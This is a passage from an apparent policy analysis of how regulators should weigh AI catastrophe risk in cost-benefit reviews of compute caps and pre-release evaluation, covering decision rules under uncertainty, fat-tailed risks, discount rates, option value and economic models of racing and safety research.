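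A related argument, the Dutch book, is meant to show that people who refuse to keep track of their probabilities will lose money. Suppose an official sells one ticket for $30 that pays $100 if an AI catastrophe happens by 2040, and another for $60 that pays $100 if it doesn't. The official collects $90 but has to pay out $100 whatever happens. The official loses $10 because the prices imply probabilities of 30% and 60%, which don't add up to 100%. Many critics reply that a sensible person would refuse to sell the tickets. Phillips-Robins accepts that people can decline a bet, but a regulator who declines to choose between a cap and no cap leaves compute uncapped.

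Sunstein agrees that choices reveal subjective probabilities but denies that this eliminates deep uncertainty. An observer could also calculate probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but nobody would conclude that the dogs know the odds. He quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who wrote that a political scientist could surely state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but asked whether anyone would act on it. Phillips-Robins answers that poor estimates should be improved, since the rules of thumb that might replace them suffer from the same human biases.

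Friedman's argument helps an agency less than it seems to. The 1.3% is inferred from the decision, so an official cannot use it to make that decision. It is still useful for checking whether the decision fits the official's stated beliefs. An official who rejects the cap because of its cost, but tells Congress that the yearly chance of catastrophe is 5%, would need to explain the discrepancy. An agency could publish the implied probability beside its decision so that others could notice such discrepancies.

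Phillips-Robins proposes that agencies quantify what they can and add a detailed argument in words, especially when the result depends on a small probability of an enormous loss. Some scientists once suggested that particle accelerators had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth, and relying on the numbers alone could have justified banning them all. He suggests that an agency start from what similar measures have usually achieved and trust a new estimate less the further it departs from that record. For example, an estimate that a local clean-up will save ten lives is believable, but an estimate of billions probably contains a mistake. This advice is harder to follow for a compute cap because no government has a record of preventing AI catastrophes.

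### One table and four rules

The table uses invented figures to show how much an agency's choice depends on its decision rule. Each figure is an option's total effect over ten years, in trillions of dollars, compared with keeping today's models and training no better ones.

| Option | New AI is harmless | Dangerous, and tests catch it before release | Dangerous, and tests catch it too late |
|---|---|---|---|
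| No cap | 10 | −50 | −50 |
| Evaluation with a power to halt | 8 | 4 | −10 |
| Compute cap | −1 | −1 | −1 |

This example assumes that harmless new AI is worth $10 trillion, a little more than the $8.25 trillion in the earlier illustration of a permanent cap. A catastrophe costs $50 trillion, or about four million deaths at $13 million each. With evaluation, the regulator blocks a dangerous model if the tests catch it before release. If they catch it only afterward, the regulator halts it once a fifth of the damage has happened. The cap costs $1 trillion to enforce and is generously assumed to always work.

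The ordinary method is to calculate each option's expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the three columns have probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, having no cap is worth 8.2, evaluation 7.7 and the cap −1, so the agency should impose no rule. If danger is three times as likely (91%, 6% and 3%), evaluation is worth 7.2 and having no cap 4.6. Evaluation becomes the better of the two when the total chance of danger exceeds about 4%. Anyone who was sure that the chance was between 5% and 20%, with the same split between the two kinds of danger, could therefore choose evaluation without settling on a number.

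Maximin does not require probabilities. The analyst finds the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are −50, −10 and, for the cap, −1, so the analyst would choose the cap.

Under the minimax regret rule, the agency chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's outcome and the best outcome in the same column. If new AI turns out to be harmless, an agency that imposed the cap has a regret of 11, because it got −1 and could have had 10. If tests would have caught the danger too late, an agency that chose evaluation has a regret of 9, the difference between −10 and −1. The largest possible regret is 54 with no cap, 9 with evaluation and 11 with the cap, so evaluation is the best option under this rule.

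A weakness of the regret rule is that adding an option it rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose somebody proposes combining the cap with a costly programme of safety research, with payoffs of −5, 0 and 3. The rule would reject this proposal because its largest regret is 15. But the proposal's payoff of 3 raises the best achievable result in the last column, which increases evaluation's largest regret from 9 to 13 while the cap's stays at 11. The agency would therefore switch from evaluation to the cap.

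The remaining rule mixes the best and worst cases. Daniel Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, finds it attractive because it requires only simple arithmetic. The analyst picks a weight α (alpha) between 0 and 1, with higher values for greater pessimism, and calculates

score = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome.

| Rule | No cap | Evaluation | Compute cap | Choice |
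|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, 3% chance of danger | 8.2 | 7.7 | −1 | No cap |
| Expected value, 9% chance of danger | 4.6 | 7.2 | −1 | Evaluation |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | −50 | −10 | −1 | Compute cap |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 54 | 9 | 11 | Evaluation |
| Weighted mix, α = 0.25 | −5 | 3.5 | −1 | Evaluation |
| Weighted mix, α = 0.6 | −26 | −2.8 | −1 | Compute cap |

An agency could also apply the weights to whole models. In Farber's example, one model predicts an expected harm of $1 billion and another predicts $10 billion, and nobody can say which is right. Before any further adjustment for risk, a pessimist with an α of 0.7 would treat the harm as $7.3 billion, and an optimist with an α of 0.2 would treat it as $2.8 billion.

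Farber likes the mixed rule partly because officials and the public can understand the three judgements it requires: which best case is plausible enough to consider, which worst case is, and how pessimistic to be. Phillips-Robins could object that α is really a probability. In a table with only two columns, where every option did best in one column and worst in the other, calculating with α would be identical to calculating with probabilities. But α makes the choice of pessimism explicit, and Farber thinks elected and appointed officials should make that choice.

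The rules agree if the worst case is bad enough. Suppose the losses in the last column were a hundred times larger, at −5,000 for no cap and −1,000 for evaluation. A loss of $5,000 trillion is a little more than the value of every American life at $13 million each. With the original probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1%, the cap now has the highest expected value, at −1 compared with about −2.2 for evaluation. The cap is also the best option under maximin, minimax regret, and the weighted mix for any α above about 0.01. Whether to include that column in the table may therefore matter more than which rule the analyst chooses.

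### When does avoiding the worst case make sense?

Maximin has obvious appeal when the worst case is human extinction, but Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it a terrible idea for regulation in general because it is likely to make people worse off. He allows that it becomes attractive under four conditions:

- The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
- They are very improbable, but so bad that preventing them is worthwhile in expected value.
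- The probabilities have "fat tails", so that extreme outcomes are more likely than usual.
- Regulators face deep uncertainty.

Under either of the first two conditions, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis might recommend the same choice as maximin. The two can differ when there are fat tails or deep uncertainty, and in those cases Sunstein warns against following maximin automatically if removing the danger would be very expensive or would forfeit very large gains.

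His later article builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin suited situations in which people cannot rely on probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, illustrates this with a choice between a gamble that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows the odds, the extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

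Sunstein points out that a rule limited to such easy cases risks being trivial. People should pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe, but real precautions cost much more. He also imagines a society that faces many catastrophic hazards with unknown odds, and many others that are extremely bad and up to 90% likely. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on one of the hazards with unknown odds and have nothing left for the likely ones.

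Some economists also object that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. In an example from Phillips-Robins, trials show that a heart drug is safe and will probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious problem that would harm millions. A regulator following maximin would reject the drug. Sunstein thinks this objection fails under pure deep uncertainty, because it relies on knowing that the bad outcome is improbable. The objection does hold when the probability of the bad outcome is known to fall within a range and every value in that range is small.

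On Sunstein's final account, maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule does not cause very large losses. The compute cap in the table fails the second condition because it gives up $11 trillion if new AI is harmless. It would come closer to meeting that condition if existing models supplied four-fifths of AI's gains, as in the earlier illustration of delayed uses. New AI would then add about $2 trillion instead of $10 trillion, and the cap would give up only $3 trillion. An agency could investigate what share of the gains existing models supply without knowing any probability of catastrophe.

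Sunstein concludes that no simple rule can settle the hardest cases, but that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He names AI as one example and accepts that people may take too many precautions. Supporters of a compute cap and supporters of evaluation with a power to halt could both quote this passage, because he doesn't say how strong the measures should be.

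### Looking for options that rarely fail

Farber argues that standard cost-benefit analysis works well for measurable risks but poorly for catastrophes whose probability nobody can measure. He does not think decision theorists have agreed on a replacement, so he recommends a set of tools and asks agencies to explain which they used and why. The tools include the weighted mix and Robust Decision Making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed to find policies that do reasonably well across many possible futures, even if they are not the best in any of them.

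An analyst starts with a computer model and several candidate policies. For AI, the model might include how fast algorithms improve, how many foreign developers join an agreement, how often tests catch a dangerous AI system, and how much people gain from new systems. The analyst runs every policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of these assumptions, then searches the results for the conditions that make each policy fail. A fixed compute cap might fail whenever algorithms improve more than tenfold a year. The analyst could then add a yearly revision of the cap, run everything again, and repeat this until the remaining weaknesses were few and clear.

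The method lets an agency use what it knows about each part of the problem without guessing an overall probability. With it, the department would not have had to choose between the threefold and sixtyfold estimates of yearly algorithmic progress. But its results can be no better than the model, and nobody has tested a model of AI catastrophe against experience. If a cap failed in 40% of the runs, that would not mean it had a 40% chance of failing, because the analyst chose which combinations to run.

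A simpler, related approach is a safe minimum standard. The agency rules out any option that could lead to an unacceptable loss and picks the best of the rest. If it considered a loss of more than $20 trillion unacceptable, it would rule out the no-cap option in the original table and choose evaluation, which has higher payoffs than the cap in two of the three columns. Farber notes that the validity of such standards is controversial. A stricter version requires the probability of a disaster to stay below a set level, but the agency doesn't know that probability.

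These methods all begin with scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how events might unfold. Farber recommends collecting experts' judgements independently before pooling them, extending existing trends, and interpreting the same data under different assumptions. He also suggests that agencies standardise their scenarios where they can, as climate scientists have done. Common scenarios would be valuable for AI because an agency that could invent new ones for every rule would be tempted to include or omit a frightening worst case depending on whether it wanted a cap.

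Farber would organise the discussion with language borrowed from the federal regulations on environmental impact statements. Those regulations required an agency to state what information was missing and why it mattered, summarise the credible evidence, and assess the possible effects, including improbable catastrophes if the analysis had scientific support and was not pure conjecture. He expected agencies and courts to find the wording familiar. The White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations in 2025, but OMB could still copy the wording.

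### Fat tails

The "tail" of a probability distribution is the part containing extreme outcomes. Human height has thin tails. About 95% of American men are between 5 feet 3 and 6 feet 3, and nobody has ever reached 9 feet. Share prices have fat tails. Phillips-Robins reports that the largest monthly rise in the S&P 500 between 1871 and 2021 was 50.3%. If monthly changes followed a normal distribution, the bell curve that fits height, the expected largest rise would have been about 16%. Pandemics, wars and earthquakes also have fat tails. Fat tails tend to appear in systems whose parts reinforce one another, and AI that helped to build more capable AI could be such a system.

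A fat tail can account for much of the total expected harm. Suppose that each time the death toll doubles, the chance of a disaster at least that large halves. Disasters that kill between two and four million people are then half as likely as those that kill between one and two million, but twice as deadly, so they add just as much to expected deaths. Each further doubling adds the same amount, and there are about 13 doublings between one million and the world's population. An analyst who ignored disasters above 100 million deaths because none had happened in modern times would miss about half of the total, whereas the omission would hardly matter if the tail were thin.

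The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the problem can be much worse than this, using climate change as his example. Scientists put a 90% chance on warming of between two and five degrees if carbon dioxide doubles, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five. If the distribution is normal, warming above six degrees is very unlikely, but if it has a fat tail, the chance of warming above ten could be more than 1%. Scientists can't tell from observations which distribution is right, because extremes are so rarely observed.

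Weitzman combined this with the usual assumption that a dollar matters more to people as they get poorer. If Jones's γ is 2, each halving of consumption roughly doubles the loss of wellbeing. If each halving is at least half as likely as the one before, the expected loss grows without limit. This is the mechanism behind Weitzman's "dismal theorem". Under its assumptions, a society should give up almost all its income to remove the danger, and an ordinary cost-benefit comparison becomes impossible.

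The main reply is that losses have a limit, because nothing in this calculation can be worse for humanity than extinction. People also accept small risks of death in exchange for other things, so they do not treat death as infinitely bad. Phillips-Robins accepts this reply but warns that the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit. In the example of doubling death tolls, raising the limit from 330 million deaths to eight billion increases the expected number of deaths by about half. If the chance fell by only 40% with each doubling, raising the limit would multiply the expected number by about two and a half. He concludes that agencies should treat such totals as rough indications.

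For AI, Weitzman's argument matters most to people who think catastrophe is very unlikely. They might dismiss a probability of one in a million, and the argument gives them a reason to ask how confident they are in the shape of the tail. Someone who accepts Ord's 10% does not need the argument, because a risk that large already carries great weight in an ordinary expected-value calculation.

### Does precaution favour a cap?

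Most versions of the precautionary principle tell governments to act firmly against an extreme threat even if its probability is unknown. Farber describes several versions that Sunstein has proposed for catastrophes. The mildest only requires regulators to take improbable catastrophes into account. A stronger one has them pay for a margin of safety, as a household buys insurance, and the strongest has them try to eliminate the worst case. An agency could follow the mildest version and still reject a compute cap. Vought's instruction to avoid a precautionary approach to AI targeted something closer to the strongest.

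Critics object that the principle can support arguments both for and against a cap. AI might design cures for terrible diseases or might destroy humanity, and Phillips-Robins argues that the principle cannot determine whether building it or refraining is riskier. A cap could also delay defences against attacks by AI that others had built in secret. The payoff table left out such harms by assuming that the cap's result was always −1. Suppose it had another column for a pandemic that only new AI could stop, with payoffs of 10 for no cap, 5 for evaluation (because testing causes some delay) and −40 for the cap. The worst outcomes would then be −50 for no cap, −10 for evaluation and −40 for the cap, so maximin would favour evaluation instead of the cap.

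The switch depends on the size of the disasters on each side. If dangerous AI could be caught too late even with evaluation, at a cost of $1,000 trillion, the cap's worst outcome of −40 would again be the least bad. People who fear extinction can therefore accept that a cap might block cures and still think precaution favours it. Their opponents would have to show that the cap could cause a comparable catastrophe or would do little to prevent the one it is meant to stop.

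Supporters of the principle, including Gardiner, also limit it to credible threats so that an opponent cannot paralyse the regulator by inventing disasters. The limit is sensible, but Phillips-Robins and Sunstein point out that it brings probabilities back in. Calling a threat unrealistic means judging its probability to be very low. A regulator who considered extinction credible but the preventable pandemic not credible, or the reverse, would have decided much of the case before applying any rule.

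Analysts also face the question of how to treat good outcomes other than preventing a disaster. Rowell (2020), in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, contrasts catastrophes, which make people poorer and sicker, with "wonders", which make them wealthier and healthier. Sunstein calls wonders miracles and suggests they may be a mirror image of worst cases. Maximin ignores them, but Farber's weighted mix gives them weight. He describes it as a precautionary principle that also guards against losing the best case. He writes that when the best case is extremely good, the mix leads to a more neutral attitude to uncertainty unless the decision-maker is very pessimistic.

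### What Circular A-4 requires

Farber and Phillips-Robins both criticised the 2003 edition of Circular A-4 in 2022. Their criticisms apply again because that edition is back in force.

A binding cap would probably pass the circular's $1 billion threshold for a formal analysis of uncertainty, so the Commerce Department would have to estimate a range of outcomes and how likely each was, not just a single figure each for costs and benefits. If it had no direct data, it would have to use simulations or experts' judgements. This is broadly what Phillips-Robins wants, though he would add guidance on catastrophes and a full argument in words.

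The circular also allows for cases where the evidence doesn't support any probabilities. An agency may then present several plausible scenarios without saying how likely each one is, along with any information that helps readers judge which is most likely. Farber thinks scenarios are the right tool but complains that the circular doesn't explain how to construct them or what to do with the results. The payoff table would satisfy the instruction as written, with or without its last column. The passage he quotes would not require the department to calculate regrets, choose an α or report which option had the least bad worst case.

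If uncertainty could change the conclusion about net benefits, the agency should consider more research before it makes the rule. The circular lets it list deferral as an alternative but warns that delay also has costs. The department could estimate some of the costs of deferring a cap, but the largest would be the chance of a catastrophe in the meantime, and that probability is unknown.

An agency should include benefits in its analysis even if it cannot put a dollar value on them. It should measure them in other units if it can, and if it can't, describe them and explain why. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), when EPA stopped putting a dollar value on some of the health benefits of cleaner air, it argued that its dollar figures had conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified, but it said it would still quantify the reductions in emissions.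 The Commerce Department could similarly count the training runs that a compute cap would stop, but the count would not show how many of the models would have been dangerous.

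## How should irreversible and distant effects be counted?

The effects of a compute cap would fall in different years, so an agency has to put them on a common scale before adding them up. The usual method is discounting, which reduces future amounts by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. The choice of percentage can decide the result of the analysis when a danger is decades away. Many supporters of AI mandates believe the danger is only a few years away, in which case the regulator's ability to undo a mistake usually matters more than the percentage.

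### Discount rates

The formula is

present value = future amount / (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *r* is the discount rate and *t* is the number of years. Someone who earns 3% a year above inflation can turn $228 billion into $1 trillion in 50 years. At a discount rate of 3%, a $1 trillion loss 50 years from now therefore counts as a loss of $228 billion today.

| A $1 trillion loss in | at 2% | at 3% | at 7% |
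|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $906 billion | $863 billion | $713 billion |
| 50 years | $372 billion | $228 billion | $34 billion |
| 200 years | $19 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.3 million |

The 2023 edition of Circular A-4 set the main discount rate at 2%. Under the restored 2003 edition, agencies calculate everything twice, at 3% and at 7%. The 3% rate is roughly what long-term government bonds used to earn after inflation, and the 7% rate is roughly the average return on private investment before tax. A rule that cost $100 billion today and was certain to prevent the loss in 50 years would pass at 3% and fail at 7%, and the agency would have to report both results.

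The 2003 edition treats effects on later generations as a special case. It accepts that people prefer to receive money sooner themselves, but questions whether society should apply that preference to descendants who have no part in the decision. If a rule has important effects on later generations, the agency may add a calculation at "a lower but positive discount rate". At 1%, for example, the loss in 50 years would count as $608 billion. The agency would still have to report the other two figures alongside this one.

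### When the danger is near

In the earlier break-even example, a measure costing $50 billion had to lower the probability of a million-death catastrophe by 0.38 percentage points, assuming the catastrophe was imminent. If it were five years away, the measure would have to lower the probability by 0.42 points at a 2% discount rate and 0.54 points at 7%. If it were 50 years away, the reductions would have to be 1.0 and 11.3 points. For someone who expects dangerous AI within five years, the dispute over discount rates therefore matters much less than the dispute over how many people would die.

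A low discount rate doesn't always help the case for a cap, because it also raises the present value of the cap's future costs. A permanent loss of $150 billion a year has a present value of $150 billion divided by the discount rate, or about $2.1 trillion at 7% and $7.5 trillion at 2%. If the cap were permanent and the catastrophe five years away, lowering the rate from 7% to 2% would raise the present value of preventing the catastrophe by 27% and make that of the cap's costs three and a half times as large.

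### Should permanent harm be discounted at all?

When the White House budget office asked for comments on its draft of the 2023 circular, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) urged it to go further. In the institute's comment, *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) suggest that a zero discount rate may be necessary for irreversible harm. They reason that a resource is worth more today than tomorrow because its owner can invest it and have more later, but nobody can invest a resource that no longer exists, so its loss should count the same whenever it happens. They also support rates that decline for more distant effects, as in Britain and France.

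Winter and colleagues also want every analysis to cover a minimum period and to include catastrophic threats, even very unlikely ones. When an agency reports who gains and who loses from a rule, they want future generations to be one of the groups. They would also require full review of any rule that might raise or lower catastrophic risk, regardless of the rule's cost. Supporters of AI mandates might not welcome that last proposal, because a reporting duty meant to reduce catastrophic risk would need the same analysis as a compute cap, even if it cost companies only a few million dollars a year.

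The British method, which LawAI praises, uses a discount rate that includes an allowance for the chance of a disaster so great that it wipes out the returns from every policy. If humanity had a 1% chance of extinction each year, the chance that anyone would be alive in 50 years to enjoy a benefit would be about 60%, so the analyst would count 60% of that benefit. An analyst would therefore give distant benefits less weight the more dangerous AI is. But a cap is meant to reduce that danger, so an analyst who treated the allowance as fixed would leave out part of the cap's benefit.

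One objection to a zero discount rate is that an agency using it would spend up to $1 trillion today to prevent a $1 trillion loss in 50 years, although $228 billion invested at 3% would cover the loss. This is a good objection where money can make up for the harm, but no fund can compensate a population that has died out.

Discounting costs but not lives leads to a paradox. Suppose a $50 billion programme would save the same number of lives whenever it began. At a 3% discount rate, postponing it for a year would lower its present cost to $48.5 billion and leave the benefit unchanged, so the agency should postpone it, and the same reasoning would apply again every year. The agency can avoid this by discounting costs and lives at the same rate, or by counting the people who might die while it waits.

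If the agency used a zero discount rate for everything, any loss that continued forever would be infinite. That would include both the output lost under a permanent cap and the loss from extinction, so the agency could not compare them. It is also hard to say which harms are irreversible. Every death is irreversible, so almost any safety rule could qualify for the special rate for irreversible harms.

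The discount rate also determines how much people not yet born can add to the total. About 3.6 million Americans are born each year. If an analyst counted each birth that extinction prevented as a loss of $13 million, which many philosophers would dispute, the yearly loss would be about $47 trillion. Continued forever and discounted at 7%, that loss adds about 16% to the value of the 330 million Americans alive today. At 2% it adds 55%, and at zero it outweighs everything else in the analysis.

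Commenting on the draft circular as a whole, the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) warned that parts of it departed from the best current economic science, and that the guidance would remain accepted and stable only if it stayed close to widely accepted methods. The final version lasted about fifteen months. If an agency justified a cap using an unusual discount rate, the next administration could undo that justification. The agency would do better to show that the cap passes a cost-benefit test at several rates, if it does.

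### The value of being able to change course

Option value is what a decision-maker gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose the next generation of AI models is worth $2 trillion if harmless, but there is a 10% chance that training it would cause a catastrophe costing $13 trillion. If the regulator had to make a permanent decision now, it should permit the training, because permitting it would be worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 13 = $0.5 trillion and forbidding it would be worth nothing.

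Suppose the regulator can impose a cap for one year at a cost of $0.1 trillion, and researchers will use the year to find out whether the models are dangerous. The regulator would then permit only harmless ones, and the expected value would be 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = $1.7 trillion. That is $1.2 trillion more than the value of training at once, even though a permanent ban is worth less than training at once. The temporary cap would still pay for itself if the research detected a dangerous model just 8% of the time, provided it never raised a false alarm.

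This calculation assumes that the regulator can lift the cap and that conditions will then be the same as before. If a foreign rival used the year to take a permanent lead, and this cost the country $1.4 trillion of the $2 trillion, the cap would be worth 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 = $0.44 trillion, a little less than training immediately. If the rival trained the dangerous model itself, the cap would not prevent the catastrophe.

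Option value can also be a reason to delay a cap. The 2003 circular recognises that delay may provide valuable information, according to *Notice & Comment*, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. If dangerous models are at least two years away, a regulator who waits a year loses no protection and might learn that the cap is unnecessary, but if they could appear within the year, waiting risks an irreversible loss.

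How permanent the other losses would be is partly a factual question. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that a company that pauses while its rivals continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. It also cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A cap could leave much of that capacity idle. But waiting to impose one isn't fully reversible either, because each year of new contracts gives more investors a reason to fight a cap. Gan's model of a pause puts a rough time limit on the lead itself, the 12 months that the follower needs to catch up. That limit hardly changes if the most dangerous period of AI development lasts 36 months instead of 18.

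In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock use option value to argue against early restrictions. They argue that rules are hard to change once adopted and that governments predict technology badly. Their example is a 1992 American law on home audio taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. They want governments to spend almost without limit on expert staff, secure testing and flexible legal powers, but to leave developers mostly unrestricted for now. They also doubt that restrictions in democracies would lower the risk if authoritarian states kept developing AI. Winter also co-wrote the LawAI comment, so a person can want permanent harm to count in full and still oppose an early cap.

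Their strategy works well if there are clear warning signs of danger and the government can act on them in time. They accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing. Supporters of a cap can reply that there might be no clear sign of danger before the catastrophe itself.

### Adopting slowly while people learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how quickly industries should switch to a new technology that might prove disastrous when society expects to learn more about the risk. The model starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will ever come. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average and does damage worth one to five times the output of each industry using the technology. Half of those industries cannot switch back.

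The estimated probability of a disaster falls slightly with each year that passes without one. By Bayes' rule, it drops from 20% to 8.4% after 20 years and to 3.3% after 40. An industry should switch to the new technology when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with that technology after a disaster. The least dangerous industries switch first, and the most dangerous wait until a disaster looks very unlikely. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, the switch should take about 40 years to complete.

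If it improves by 3.8% a year instead, the switch should take almost 60 years. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the first industries still switch sooner with the faster technology, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the dangerous industries wait longer. This is because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more powerful technology does more damage, so faster growth makes it more harmful for an industry to get stuck with the technology.

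These results depend heavily on the assumed discount rate of 4%. With the same equations, the slower technology takes just over 60 years to spread completely at 3% and about 28 years at 7%, the two rates in Circular A-4. At 7% the faster technology takes only about 20 years, so the surprising result disappears.

The conclusions also depend on other assumptions. If every industry could switch back after a disaster, each should adopt the technology as soon as it was better than the old one. If the damage were smaller than the gains, faster growth would call for faster adoption. The economists also assume that people learn at the same speed no matter how few industries use the technology, and they advise interpreting their conclusions with caution.

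The study supports a compute cap only indirectly. Its economists would restrict where people use the technology but let it keep improving. They propose taxing each industry for the expected damage that its companies would otherwise ignore, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it has a good record. A compute cap would hold back safe and dangerous uses alike. It makes more sense if the danger comes from training itself or if nobody can control how people use the trained model.

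### Testing before release, and why a tax may fail

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a setting in which people can learn by testing as well as by waiting. A developer can release a product to everyone at once or to a small group first, and a larger group is more likely to reveal any harm. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator, who cannot tell by how much.

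A tax on harm can fail when the developer is more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose a product would earn $10 billion, and the regulator expects it to do $15 billion of harm to other people while the developer expects $2 billion. If the law makes the developer pay for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to keep $8 billion and releases the product, although the regulator expects a net loss of $5 billion. The regulator could charge a higher tax in advance to correct for the optimism, but it doesn't know what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic if that lowered their tax.

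Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage process. The regulator first permits full release or limits the product to a test group, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. The test group should be larger when the information is worth more and smaller when each additional user is likely to cause more harm. In their model, this process gives the best result without the regulator having to know what the developer believes. They cite the restricted release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 as evidence that companies will test this way voluntarily.

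The tax that fails is an ordinary flat charge per licence. A penalty that took all the revenue of any developer who exceeded the approved number of users would work, but it is the same limit in another form. The "best result" also depends on the regulator's own estimate of the risks, so a regulator who was too fearful would block useful products. Liability becomes more attractive if developers understand the risks better than regulators do and courts can make them pay. Joshua Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability does better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. It does worse when the harm far exceeds what the company can pay, as it would in a catastrophe.

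The case for a trial release depends on being able to end it. When nobody can reverse a release, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator should permit products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the rest. They also assume that harm grows with the number of users, so a small trial is only slightly dangerous. That assumption would fail for an AI system that could escape its developer's control or whose weights anyone could copy. Testers would need to find the danger in the laboratory, so a mandatory evaluation before release would suit such a system better than a public trial.

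### Would companies slow down by themselves?

If rival developers would slow down out of self-interest, a mandate would add little. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can each race, pause or choose any speed in between. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady pace. When the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge, both companies face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good.

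If the yearly risk is the same however far ahead of safety they are, the two companies earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever when

yearly risk > (1 − *g*) × (growth in profits when both race)

where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the fastest possible development. If racing raises both companies' profits by 20% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the risk must exceed 10% a year. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At an intermediate risk each company will slow down if it expects the other to, and will race otherwise. Only when the risk is high does racing stop being stable.

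These companies care about lost profits and ignore everyone else's losses. In the example, they would race at a 1% yearly risk of disaster, a hundred times the level British nuclear regulators treat as unacceptable for a member of the public. An agency therefore shouldn't assume voluntary restraint in its baseline just because the disaster would hurt the companies too.

Faster safety progress makes restraint more likely, and so does a lower discount rate, because a company that values future profits highly has more to lose. Secrecy makes restraint less likely, because a company that can hide its best system for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A reporting duty could therefore help companies slow down together, and an analysis that counted only the paperwork costs would leave out that benefit.

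Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances as quickly when both companies pause. If researchers need newer AI systems to make progress on safety, a pause would slow that progress and be less beneficial. If executives cared about the victims as well as their profits, the companies would start holding back at a lower level of risk.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator who fears both a catastrophe and a lost lead can limit both. The first limit caps the monthly chance of losing control of AI at about 1%. The second sets a deadline for each advance of 12 months after it would come at full speed. The scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all mental work. Its main figures come from the AI Futures Project, according to which this period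 lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

Without protection, the last system in the scenario would exceed the ceiling by a factor of 57, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If a laboratory devoted all its compute to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months. The ceiling and the deadline can both be met only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2/30). At half the assumed productivity, the task would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to give up either the ceiling or the deadline.

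In Gan's main plan, the laboratory first puts all its compute into safety research, then develops AI at the original pace, so every advance is delayed by the length of this learning period. Because its compute quadruples every year, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research. The plan needs safety research to be up to 21% more productive than the bare minimum. At that level, the plan lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, 7.5 months of learning is enough and the loss falls to 4.1%.

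A pause ends the danger of training stronger systems but not the danger from those already in use, so it does much less to reduce risk if safety research makes no progress in the meantime. An agency that proposed a waiting period would therefore need to estimate what researchers could learn during it. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and different assumptions about it could reverse the result of the agency's analysis. Lessons from today's systems may also lose their value as AI changes.

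*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses the same scenario to examine who should give up compute for safety. If customers accept a loss equal to about two months of services, safety research can grow from 5% of a laboratory's compute to nearly 15%. Spending more of that compute early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any advance in AI. Among plans that could also slow research, the best one tested with the same loss to customers lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. A rule that reserved compute for safety might achieve most of what a slowdown would, though few regulators would be satisfied with a 51% chance of catastrophe.

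The discount rate hardly affects this comparison. With AI of a given quality, the value of customer services grows by about 5.5% a month after discounting at 3% a year, and by about 5.2% at 7%. How the laboratory's compute is used after development is complete matters more. If customers can then use most of the compute that research no longer needs, finishing late deprives them of a great deal of value, and taking the compute for safety from them now loses less value than slowing research. If they would end up with less than about 64% of all compute, slowing research loses less.

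The answer also changes if capability research takes more than 64% of a laboratory's compute, because taking compute from a larger share delays the research less. According to Anthropic's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If about nine-tenths of that went to capability research, the research share would pass 64%, and slowing that research would be the cheaper way for Anthropic to pay for safety.

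## Does a duty to analyse first improve rules or only delay them?

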